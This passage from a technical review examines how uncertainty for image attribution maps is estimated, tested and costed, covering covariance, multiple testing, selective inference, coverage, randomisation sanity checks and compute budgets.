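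Surprisingly, the summary that uses less information does better in this test. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because a pair's covariance is hard to divide between its two features, and because covariance describes only the immediate surroundings of the original input, which the test moves away from as it replaces more features. Both explanations are plausible, but neither justifies ignoring covariances in an error bar. The test ranks single features by how much they contribute to the uncertainty of the *prediction*, whereas the uncertainty of a region's score includes the off-diagonal entries by definition. Using the diagonal alone would give 10 instead of 55.

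The test also had no images. For images, Bley and colleagues trained five VGG-16 networks to classify faces as male or female, after removing every face with glasses from the training data. Their diagonal LRP maps then showed the glasses as a main source of uncertainty, but much less so after they fine-tuned the networks on the missing pictures. They found the same with hats. This is encouraging, but they examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty had fallen most after fine-tuning, which makes a clear result more likely.

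In their study of German electricity prices, the off-diagonal entries revealed a link that the diagonal can miss, between high renewable output and low demand around midnight during a storm in February 2020. This link suggested that the difference between demand and renewable supply was a main driver of price uncertainty.

### Using the covariances without storing them

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ input values. The full covariance matrix has $150{,}528^2$ entries, or about 22.7 billion, which take up about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing only one of each symmetric pair halves this.

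Almost all of the space needed to store the full covariance matrix would be redundant. The matrix is computed from $K$ maps of deviations from the mean, which add up to zero at every pixel, so at most $K-1$ of the maps are independent and the matrix has rank at most $K-1$. Thirty maps contain all the information in the matrix and take up 18 megabytes. The standard deviation of a region's score can be found by summing each map over the region and taking the standard deviation of the 30 totals. This calculation accounts for every covariance between pixels without computing any of them. Publishing the members' maps, or at least their totals over named regions, is a better correction than publishing a larger table of uncertainties.

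Because of the low rank, five networks can also show variation in at most four of the 150,528 directions. The lack of variation in the other directions reflects the size of the ensemble, not the certainty of the map. The matrix has no inverse, so standard joint tests of many pixels don't work without further assumptions. Single correlations are unreliable too. For two pixels with independent scores, the estimated correlation is typically about 0.5 away from zero with five networks and 0.19 with thirty. The standard deviation of a region's total is easier to estimate, because each of the $K$ networks gives one total. With thirty networks and roughly normal totals, the estimate is typically off by about 13 percent.

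### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

Readers may use error bars to pick out the pixels whose intervals exclude zero. Summing over the colour channels gives one score for each of the picture's 50,176 pixels. Even if the true mean score across networks were zero for every pixel, a test at the 5 percent level would still flag about 2,500 of them.

Correlation between pixels does not change the expected number of false positives, but it does change how they are arranged. Independent false positives would be scattered across the image. When neighbouring scores rise and fall together, the false positives form patches, which viewers readily mistake for objects.

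The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent under any kind of dependence. Each pixel is then tested at a level of one in a million. If the scores are roughly normal, a pixel's mean must lie about 6 standard errors from zero with 30 networks and about 50 with five, so a five-network ensemble can hardly ever flag a pixel.

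A less strict method uses the correlations between pixels. If no pixel matters and the scores vary symmetrically around zero, flipping the sign of a whole map produces an equally likely map. The analyst flips a random selection of the $K$ maps, records the largest test statistic anywhere in the picture, and repeats this many times. A pixel counts as significant if its original statistic exceeds the recorded maximum in 95 percent of the repeats. Because each flip applies to a complete map, it preserves the correlations between pixels. Five networks are again too few, because they allow only 16 distinct patterns of flips, which makes the smallest possible $p$-value 0.0625.

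### Regions chosen from the same picture

Testing one region instead of 50,176 pixels removes most of the difficulty, but only if the analyst chose the region beforehand. Usually the analyst tests whatever region the map highlighted. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) call this double-dipping in *si4onnx*, because the analyst uses the same image to form the hypothesis and to test it. Selective inference corrects for this by measuring how surprising the result is among only those images that would have led to the same region.

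Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, apply this to brain scans. Their salient region contains every pixel whose class activation score exceeds a threshold. They test whether the region's average brightness differs from that of the same area in a healthy person's scan. Let $z$ be this difference in units of its standard deviation, and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of differences for which the network would still have highlighted exactly this region. The selective $p$-value is

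$$p = P\big(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big),$$

where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution if there is no real difference.

If the observed difference is 2, an ordinary test gives $p = 0.046$. But if the network highlights this region only when the difference exceeds 1.5 in either direction, we test only differences that large. The selective p-value, which accounts for this, is $0.046/0.134 = 0.34$, so the result is not evidence of a real difference.

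The hard part is finding $\mathcal{Z}$. Miwa and colleagues hold everything in the two scans fixed except the difference, which leaves a single line of possible scans. Convolutions, ReLU units and max-pooling are piecewise linear, so each pixel's activation score consists of straight segments along this line. The points where the segments cross the threshold give $\mathcal{Z}$ exactly. Attention layers are not piecewise linear, so *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) searches the line in small steps, whose size depends on how fast the attention scores change. Its test compares the highlighted region with the rest of the same picture.

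In one scan without a tumour, the convolutional network's region had an ordinary $p$-value of 0.00 and a selective one of 0.43. In another, the transformer's region had values of 0.000 and 0.801. When a tumour was present, both $p$-values were close to zero. On simulated pictures of pure noise, the selective test kept false positives at the intended rate, but the ordinary test did not. A test based on shuffling the pixels also failed, which Katsuoka and colleagues attribute to a few very bright pixels that can produce a highlighted region even in a shuffled picture. The Bonferroni correction was valid but had little power, because it must account for all $2^n$ possible regions in a picture of $n$ pixels.

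Miwa and colleagues' test assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. If the noise in a 100-pixel region had a correlation of 0.3 between pixels, the test would understate the standard deviation of the region's average brightness by the same factor of 5.5 as before. Shiraishi and colleagues allow correlated noise if its covariance is known or can be estimated from other images. Their test worked in simulations with such noise, but it produced too many false positives under one skewed kind of noise. The simulations used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, which have about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual 224 × 224.

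The search also takes a lot of computation, because it has to run the network at many points along the line. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search by tracking a lower and an upper bound on the $p$-value and stopping once both are on the same side of 0.05. This was faster than a full search in all the paper's experiments and gave the same decisions.

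A small selective $p$-value means that the highlighted pixels differ in brightness by more than noise would explain, not that the network relied on them. A white hospital stamp would pass the test easily, while a tumour that differs from healthy tissue only in texture might fail. The test accounts for noise in the input but does not measure how the map would change with another network.

For variation between networks, a simpler remedy is to split the ensemble. Katsuoka and colleagues point out that one cannot split a single picture into a part for choosing the region and a part for testing it. An ensemble, however, provides many maps of that picture. With 30 networks, the analyst can choose the region from 15 maps and use the other 15 to estimate its total score and standard error. This requires only one test, and the standard error already accounts for correlations between pixels because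 it is calculated from the region's totals. Using only 15 maps for the estimate makes the standard error 1.41 times as large as it would be with all 30.

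## Tests of whether the error bars can be trusted

The direct test of an interval is its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the value it is meant to contain. Coverage can't be measured on real photographs because nobody knows the correct score of any pixel. Artificial images only partly solve this problem. For example, Bykov and colleagues pasted digits onto unrelated backgrounds, so they knew which pixels should matter, but not what score each pixel should get.

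Measuring coverage therefore requires a defined target. For real images, one workable target is the mean map over all the networks that a training procedure could produce. An analyst could estimate this target by averaging the maps from 200 trained networks, then count how often intervals from separate five-network ensembles contain that estimate.

How often an interval covers its target depends heavily on what the target is. Suppose a pixel's scores are normally distributed across networks, and the interval is the mean score of five networks plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It contains the mean over all networks 88 percent of the time, less than the intended 95 because five networks give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. It contains the score from one further network only 53 percent of the time.

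### Intervals for the best possible model

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, chose a more ambitious target. Let $\phi(f)$ be the explanation of a model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the model with the lowest expected loss on new data among all those the analyst could have trained. They look for a set $C$ with

$$P\big(\phi(f^*) \in C\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the class of models includes the true relation between inputs and labels, $f^*$ is that relation, and the interval describes the data rather than any trained network. They build such sets in three ways.

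Their frequentist set starts from a bound $\epsilon_n$ on the gap between any model's training loss and its expected loss. When the bound holds, the training loss of $f^*$ is at most $2\epsilon_n$ above the lowest achievable one. The set consists of the explanations of all models within that margin, so it is a Rashomon set whose tolerance comes from theory. If a dimple-based and a grass-based classifier were both optimal, the set would include both explanations. To find the ends of the interval, Marx and colleagues train models on a mixture of the loss and the attribution itself, which pushes the attribution as low or as high as the loss allows. This search can miss the extremes and leave the interval too narrow. The bound is a worse problem for image networks, because a network that can memorise random labels has such a large $\epsilon_n$ that the margin excludes almost no models.

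The Bayesian set comes from drawing models from the exact posterior, computing attributions for each one and taking quantiles of those attributions. The guarantee holds for any number of draws, because one more draw would be equally likely to fall at any rank among them. But nobody can draw from the exact posterior of an image network, and the guarantee doesn't cover approximations such as dropout.

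The conformal set needs only a prior distribution over models:

1. Draw a model $f_t$ from the prior and use it to give the real inputs new labels.
2. Train a network on these artificial labels in the usual way.
3. Measure the distance between the trained network's explanation and the explanation of $f_t$.
4. Repeat this $T$ times and find the distance that about 95 percent of the repeats stay within. With $T = 100$, it is the 96th smallest.
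5. Train a network on the real labels and extend the interval by that distance on both sides of its explanation.

The artificial labels provide a known right answer, which real data lack, but the guarantee holds only on average over models drawn from the prior.

Marx and colleagues checked coverage on a linear problem with three features, two of them correlated at 0.99. They drew 100 true models, generated 100 examples from each, and computed 95 percent intervals for the Shapley values. They compared these with a naive interval, the spread of explanations across 100 fitted ridge regressions.

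| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 0.96 | 1.05 |

The naive row is most relevant to bootstrap and ensemble error bars, which also measure the spread across refitted models. In a related example, where only one of the two correlated features affected the labels, the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance. This is probably because ridge regression penalises large weights, so it splits the weight between near-identical features even when only one affects the labels. Every refit then has the same error, so the spread across refits doesn't reflect it. Coverage for the two correlated features was probably lower than 0.51, since that figure also includes the uncorrelated feature.

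The narrowest interval had the worst coverage, so width alone is a poor measure of quality. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) compares LIME-style explainers on credit and income data by the average width of their 90 percent intervals, and treats narrow intervals as a sign that the explainer separates important features from unimportant ones. That is right only if the narrow intervals still contain the value being estimated 90 percent of the time.

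Marx and colleagues also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. When the true coefficients averaged 1 and the prior assumed 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 0.75, while conformal coverage rose to 0.99 with slightly wider intervals. Coverage stayed at 0.96 or above for both methods when the variance of the true coefficients was halved.

Marx and colleagues could not test coverage in their image experiment, because nobody knows the best possible digit classifier. They trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST digits and computed conformal intervals for Deep SHAP, which combines SHAP with DeepLIFT. The intervals shrank quickly as the training set grew and were negligible by 10,000 digits. Networks trained on MNIST may soon agree, but Marx and colleagues point out that the narrow intervals may also reflect the prior. They used a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred either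 on zero or on a network partly trained on other digits, and neither choice has much justification. Another reason to doubt the negligible widths is that the networks Black and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST had very different gradient maps, despite its 60,000 training pictures. That result does not contradict the MNIST one, because the pictures and the explainer were different.

### Conformal intervals across pictures

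A more common kind of conformal interval is calibrated on real inputs instead of simulated models, so it needs no prior. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) derive one for Shapley values. They fit the model on half the data and compute the Shapley value of feature $j$ for every example in the other half. The interval runs between two quantiles of these values. For a new example from the same population, it contains the feature's Shapley value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the model. They confirmed this coverage in a simulation with ten features.

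The guarantee averages over inputs, and the interval is the same for all of them. That may be useful for a column such as income, which means the same thing in every row, but pixel 5,000 can show something different in each photograph. Suppose a golf ball covers that pixel in 4 percent of photographs and the pixel's score is close to zero in all the others. A 90 percent interval leaves out the top 5 percent of scores, so it stays close to zero and could have exactly 90 percent coverage while missing the score in every photograph where the ball covers the pixel.

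Watson and colleagues say that the result is less applicable to images, because a pixel has no stable interpretation from one image to the next. The interval also describes how one fixed model's scores vary between pictures, not how they would change if the model were retrained, and anyone with the model can compute the score for a given picture directly. Aligned images such as brain scans are a better fit, but even for these the interval's width does not measure how scores would differ in other networks.

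### A small spread for guided backpropagation

Without a target for coverage, researchers have judged error bars by how they look and by indirect scores. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined four uncertainty methods with two gradient-based explainers, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The uncertainty methods were deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Monte Carlo DropConnect and Flipout, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight and draws new weights for each run. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of faces labelled by expression, and left out LIME for images because of the computation it required.

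For each combination, they drew maps of the mean, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation. On images of a truck from CIFAR-10 and a surprised face from FER+, guided backpropagation had stronger means on the relevant regions and lower standard deviations than Integrated Gradients, whose maps were more scattered. They concluded that any of the four uncertainty methods gives useful and highly confident explanations when paired with guided backpropagation.

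To go beyond looking, they used pixel deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the class score, so a good map gives a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a noisy picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. They ordered the pixels once by the mean map and once by the SD map. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the areas were:

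| Uncertainty method | Pixel order | Guided backpropagation: insertion | Guided backpropagation: deletion | Integrated Gradients: insertion | Integrated Gradients: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Deep ensemble | SD | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | Mean | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Dropout | SD | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| DropConnect | Mean | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
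| DropConnect | SD | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Flipout | Mean | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Flipout | SD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Guided backpropagation did better on deletion and Integrated Gradients slightly better on insertion, so the more "certain" explainer wasn't clearly the more accurate one. On FER+, with pixels ordered by the mean map, Integrated Gradients had the higher insertion score in 28 of 32 combinations of expression and uncertainty method and tied in the other four. Deletion scores on FER+ were mixed, and with Flipout the class score sometimes rose as the pixels marked as relevant were removed.

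The SD maps did almost as well as the mean maps, so the pixels with the most uncertain attribution scores were largely the important ones. This is expected if the SD grows with the score. Deletion and insertion are odd tests of an SD map, because an accurate error bar need not be large on the most important pixels. The ensemble's poor deletion scores are also weak evidence about its maps, since they depend partly on how fast each model's class score drops when any pixels are removed, important or not.

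### Insensitivity to the trained weights

An explainer that depends only weakly on the weights will vary little when the weights change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found signs of this in guided backpropagation. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not in any of the architectures and data sets they tried. The guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. When the researchers instead trained networks on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

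Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, report that the guided backpropagation map stays the same when only the last layer is random, although that layer determines the predicted class. They found the same weakness in several forms of LRP, including the positive-weights rule that Fischer and Schneider used for their dropout maps. That rule multiplies the relevance by one non-negative matrix per layer, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{\top}$. Whatever vector $v$ arrives from the later layers, the result is

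$$c\,\gamma^{\top}v = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,c,$$

which always has the pattern $c$. The later layers can only rescale it. In one photograph, maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Dropout in the last layers would have little effect on the pattern of such a map, however uncertain those layers were.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) uses a network with one hidden layer of random weights to explain why guided backpropagation maps are insensitive to a network's weights. A ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the picture. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of active units, leaving out those with negative relevance. The components along the picture accumulate while those in other directions cancel, so with enough units the map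 becomes a scaled copy of the picture. Ordinary gradients mix positive and negative relevance, so the components along the picture cancel too. An ensemble of wide networks of this kind would therefore have almost no spread in its normalised guided backpropagation maps, even though none of its members had been trained.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), however, argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that maps from trained and random networks look alike because of the usual test pictures. An MNIST picture contains nothing except a digit, so a correct map and a map from a random network may both highlight the digit. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After they fine-tuned a ResNet18 on this task, guided backpropagation highlighted only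 the relevant photograph. With random weights, or without the fine-tuning, it highlighted both.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that these randomisation tests favour noisy maps, because pure noise changes completely whenever the weights do. It also reports that guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat several gradient methods in tests that cover parts of the image and track the prediction.

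Guided backpropagation therefore responds to training, at least when a picture contains something irrelevant to leave out. But its maps also reproduce much of the picture itself, which is the same for every network. This shared content raises the mean without adding to the spread, so it lowers the coefficient of variation even if the networks disagree about everything else. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro cannot separate this effect from real agreement. In another experiment, on FER+, they explained the correct expression instead of the predicted one, and the guided backpropagation maps changed even less than the Integrated Gradients maps. They suggest that most members had predicted the correct expression anyway, but the maps would also change little if guided backpropagation were insensitive to the class. Computing the coefficient of variation for an ensemble of untrained networks would take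 little computation and serve as a control. If it were just as low, the low value after training would not be evidence that the networks agreed about what they had learned.

### Randomising weights and labels

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted the randomisation tests to error bars in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*. They reason that destroying information in a model should make its explanations less certain. In the weight test, they randomise the layers one at a time, starting from the input, and the standard deviation of the attributions should rise. In the data test, they train a second model on shuffled labels, and its attributions should have a larger standard deviation than those of the model trained on real labels.

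On California Housing, a table of house prices with eight features, the results were:

| Uncertainty method | Guided backpropagation: weights | Guided backpropagation: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

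Ensembles passed all four tests and DropConnect passed none. Dropout failed half of its tests here, although Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout and ensembles always pass. The comparison also gives ensembles an advantage, because the other three methods acted only on the last layer of a small network, while the ensemble's members differed in every layer.

The expected outcome is more reasonable for ensembles than for dropout. Independently randomised ensemble members become unrelated functions, so their maps differ more. The dropout spread is proportional to the contributions of the hidden units, so it can rise or fall depending on whether the random weights are larger or smaller than the trained ones. A dropout failure may therefore reflect the scale of the new weights more than the quality of the original error bars.

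On CIFAR-10 they tested only dropout, and they changed the criterion. Instead of asking whether the standard deviation rose, they compared the maps before and after randomisation with the structural similarity index and counted a fall as a pass. These were the similarities after training on shuffled labels:

| Explainer | Mean map | SD map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.51 |

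Both explainers passed, although the standard deviation map for Integrated Gradients hardly changed when the model was trained on meaningless labels. In the weight test, the example maps for Integrated Gradients turned almost blank as more layers were randomized. This meant the standard deviation had fallen, which was the opposite of the stated expectation but still counted as a pass. Guided backpropagation changed more than Integrated Gradients in the label test, which is some evidence that it is not completely insensitive to the labels. The main gap is that the ensemble, the only method that passed consistently, was never tested on images. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye present the results as a demonstration of the tests and not as a final verdict on the methods.

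### Eight scores on wine and digits

Schiller and colleagues applied more metrics to the same kind of numbers in their March 2026 comparison of dropout and DropConnect. They square the SD map and treat the result as an uncertainty attribution, which is valid only for explainers whose scores add up to the output, such as LRP or Integrated Gradients. They used Wine Quality, a table with 11 measurements per wine, and MNIST, with 100 test cases in each of five training splits.

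**Repeatability** is the similarity between variance maps from repeated runs with new random seeds. On Wine Quality with dropout, the rank correlation was 0.97 for Integrated Gradients, 0.13 for LIME and 0.01 for a sampling version of SHAP. The LIME and SHAP rankings were close to random because the explainers' own sampling noise hid the differences between features. Cosine similarity barely reflected this, at 0.95 for LIME and 0.96 for SHAP, because any two lists of positive numbers of similar size point in roughly the same direction. On MNIST, every rank correlation was 1.00 to two decimals. High repeatability shows that the analyst drew enough dropout samples to estimate the dropout variance precisely, though that variance may still be the wrong one.

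Bley and colleagues used a replacement test called feature flipping, in which a smaller area under the curve is better. On MNIST, where the test blurs pixels instead of replacing them, the area was about 0.75 for all four explainers with dropout and 0.49 to 0.51 with DropConnect. Schiller and colleagues caution that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so removing one source of uncertainty can introduce another.

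**Relative rank improvement** tests whether added uncertainty reaches the altered features. It makes a feature abnormal and compares its place in the variance ranking before and after:

$$\mathrm{RRI} = \frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}}.$$

A feature that moves from tenth place to fifth scores 0.5. On Wine Quality, where the test set a measurement four standard deviations above its mean, LRP and the gradient methods scored about 0.7, SHAP −0.5 and LIME −2.0. On MNIST the test inverted the colours of 25 patches per picture, and every combination scored below zero:

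| Explainer | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Input × Gradient | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.14 | −0.17 |

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that altering a patch made its attribution more certain. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the attributions or the metric is at fault, but there is good reason to suspect the metric, because it weights falls in rank more heavily than rises. With 11 features, a rise can score at most 0.91, while a fall from first place to last scores −10. If the ranks before and after were random, the average score would be −0.65, which is close to the score for SHAP.

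Inverting the colours makes this worse. Input × Gradient multiplies by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does much the same. If black is stored as zero, a white pixel turned black gets an attribution of exactly zero in every dropout sample, so it has zero variance and drops to the bottom of the ranking. A pixel on the digit that falls from 20th place to 600th scores −29, which cancels the gains of at least 29 background pixels. The averages could therefore be negative even if most altered pixels rose in the ranking.

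**Uncertainty conveyance similarity** compares the measured variances with those given by a formula that treats the attribution as a linear function of the hidden units. For Input × Gradient on MNIST, the cosine similarity was 0.08 with dropout and 0.99 with DropConnect.

This last gap helps explain why DropConnect did better on most of the metrics. To save computation, Schiller and colleagues applied DropConnect only to the final layer, but applied dropout to all the fully connected layers. An attribution is much closer to linear in the final layer's weights than in the earlier layers' weights, so this setup nearly guarantees that a linear formula fits DropConnect. The two methods also had different drop rates. A fair comparison would apply both to the same layers, since masks in the final layer can only reweight features that the network already has. DropConnect had no advantage on the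 test of altered patches.

The metrics were also weakly correlated with one another. Rank improvement and conveyance similarity are both meant to measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features, yet on Wine Quality their correlations across test cases lay between −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that the two capture different aspects of the same property. Noise is another possible reason, at least on MNIST, where rank improvement's ordering of the explainers was almost unrelated from one picture to another (0.03). The wines with good feature-flipping scores were largely the same across explainers (0.82), but the digits with good scores were not (0.04). Schiller and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together.

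Even together, the eight scores would not test the width of the error bars, and so would not test their coverage, because each score depends only on the order, direction or relative size of the variances.

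## What the error bars cost on images

A coverage test against the mean map of 200 networks requires training all 200, plus more networks for the intervals under test. Ordinary error bars need fewer networks, but the compute they require still grows with the number of members $K$.

Let $T$ be the cost of one training run, $N$ the number of pictures to explain, $m$ the number of model evaluations the explainer needs for one map, and $c$ the cost of one evaluation. An evaluation is one run of the network on one version of the picture, including the backward pass if the explainer uses gradients. The total costs are

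$$C_{\text{ensemble}} = K\,T + N K m\,c, \qquad C_{\text{dropout}} = T + N K m\,c.$$

The bootstrap takes as much compute as an ensemble, because every resample is as large as the original data set. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network instead of $K$, but it doesn't reduce the compute for explanations, because each thinned network needs its own complete attribution map.

Error bars on a prediction take much less computation than error bars on an attribution map, because each member runs only once per picture. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) puts Monte Carlo dropout at 10 to 100 passes per input and LIME at 1,000 to 10,000 evaluations. Error bars on a LIME map require the product of the two, or 10,000 to a million evaluations per picture.

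### Evaluations for 30 members

The factor $m$ varies more between explainers than any other part of the formula. Mikriukov and colleagues use 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses 1,000 altered pictures for LIME. RISE is among the most compute-intensive common explainers. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked picture. The original paper, *RISE* (2018), uses 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

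| Explainer | Evaluations per map | Evaluations for 30 members | The same in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | 20 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
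| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |

The last column puts gradient methods and masking methods on the same scale. Most of the arithmetic in the forward pass is multiplying activations by weights. The backward pass to the pixels multiplies gradients by the same weights, which takes about as much work, so a gradient evaluation takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Training needs another multiplication of that size to get the gradients for the weights, which brings the total to about three forward passes.

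Explaining many pictures can take more computation than training the network. In their control experiment with ordinary gradient descent, Woerl and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, so each training picture went through the network 30 times. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, that is equivalent to about 90 forward passes per training picture. A map from Integrated Gradients takes about 100. On the same schedule, training a network on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 would take about as much computation as explaining 45,000 pictures with Integrated Gradients, 4,500 with LIME, or 560 with RISE at 8,000 masks.

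The saving from dropout therefore depends on how many pictures need error bars. Replacing 30 of these networks with 30 dropout masks saves about 97 percent of the total for a single picture with Integrated Gradients, but about 5 percent for 10,000 pictures with RISE.

### From evaluations to hours

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients takes 1.586 milliseconds per step with ResNet-101 on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. At 50 steps, one map takes 0.08 seconds and 30 members take 2.4 seconds. This is fast enough for a single scan, but the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 33 hours.

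The figure is similar on an older card, the RTX 3090. *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports 0.099 seconds for an Integrated Gradients map and 0.020 seconds for Grad-CAM++, so 30 members would take 3 seconds and 0.6 seconds. On the same type of card, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports 6.34 seconds per RISE map with VGG16. Thirty members would take over three minutes per image, and the ImageNet validation set would take 110 days.

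The number of evaluations is only a rough guide to running time, though. Nishankar and colleagues found that LIME averaged 1.49 seconds and RISE 0.67 seconds across their eight networks, which reverses their order in the table. Danese and colleagues timed several explainners on a picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, including all the work outside the network. LIME took 171 seconds for 1,000 passes, while HSIC, another method based on random masks, took 1.6 seconds for 1,536. LIME was therefore over 160 times slower per pass, probably because it spent most of its time dividing the picture into regions and building the altered copies. The division into regions doesn't depend on the weights, so an analyst with 30 members needs to divide the picture only once.

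The remaining computation must be repeated for each member. *U-SEG* (2026), a study of image segmentation, found that the time per picture was roughly proportional to the number of samples. The time per sample can differ between methods, however. In Maganti's comparison on retinal photographs, a dropout pass took about 0.05 seconds, but each ensemble member took 0.7 to 0.8. If the members share one design, their arithmetic is much the same, so the gap may come from loading new weights for each member. Thirty copies of ViT-B/16, with about 86 million weights each, occupy 10 gigabytes. Running all the pictures through one member before loading the next avoids most of the loading delay.

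Training and running the ensemble members in parallel on more hardware shortens the wait. It reduces neither the total computation nor the storage, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that replace engineering simulations.

### Larger pictures

Resolution raises the cost of each pass first. In a convolutional network, the work grows with the number of pixels, so doubling the side of the picture quadruples it. A vision transformer has an additional term, because attention compares every patch with every other. For $P$ patches and an internal width of $D$, one standard layer needs about

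$$12\,P D^2 + 2\,P^2 D$$

multiplications. The first term covers the work done on each patch separately and the second covers the comparisons. ViT-B/16 has $D = 768$, so the second term overtakes the first only above 4,608 patches.

| Side of the picture | Patches | Cost of a pass, convolutional | Cost of a pass, ViT-B/16 | Share of the comparisons in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 196 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
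| 448 | 784 | 4 | 4.5 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 21 | 38 | 47% |

At ordinary image sizes, then, attention's quadratic growth hardly matters for computing time. Memory becomes a problem sooner, especially for gradient explainers, which need the forward pass's intermediate results during the backward pass. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 attention matrices each. At four bytes per entry, these matrices take up almost 10 gigabytes for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, compared with 22 megabytes at 224 × 224. Some software recomputes the matrices instead of storing them, but this takes extra arithmetic.

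Masking methods face a second increase, in the number of passes. Occlusion covers one square patch at a time. With patches of side $w$ on a picture of side $L$, it needs

$$1 + (L/w)^2$$

passes. For 32-pixel patches, that is 50 passes at 224 × 224 and 65,537 at 8,192 × 8,192. Since each pass also costs about 1,340 times as much in a convolutional network, the whole map costs about 1.75 million times as much. Methods that examine pairs of patches are worse off, because their number of passes alone grows with $L^4$. For gradient methods the number of passes stays the same at any size.

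In practice, people avoid this growth by enlarging the patches along with the image. Occlusion with its usual settings still takes 50 passes at 8,192 × 8,192, but each patch is then 1,170 pixels wide. Danese and colleagues tested the effect on the maps using artificial scenes in which a small target determined the label. At the largest image size, the methods that enlarge their patches or masks put the highest score on the target in at most 7 percent of scenes. Error bars on such a map may be practical to compute, and even narrow, but the map is too coarse to locate the evidence.

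Storage also grows with the number of pixels. Thirty maps with one score per pixel take up 6 megabytes at 224 × 224 and 8 gigabytes at 8,192 × 8,192. An analyst who needs only the mean and SD maps can keep running totals and discard each member's map. Percentiles and the uncertainty of whole regions can't be computed from those totals. Neither image size requires storing the covariance matrix, which is far larger than the thirty maps.

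### Gigapixel slides

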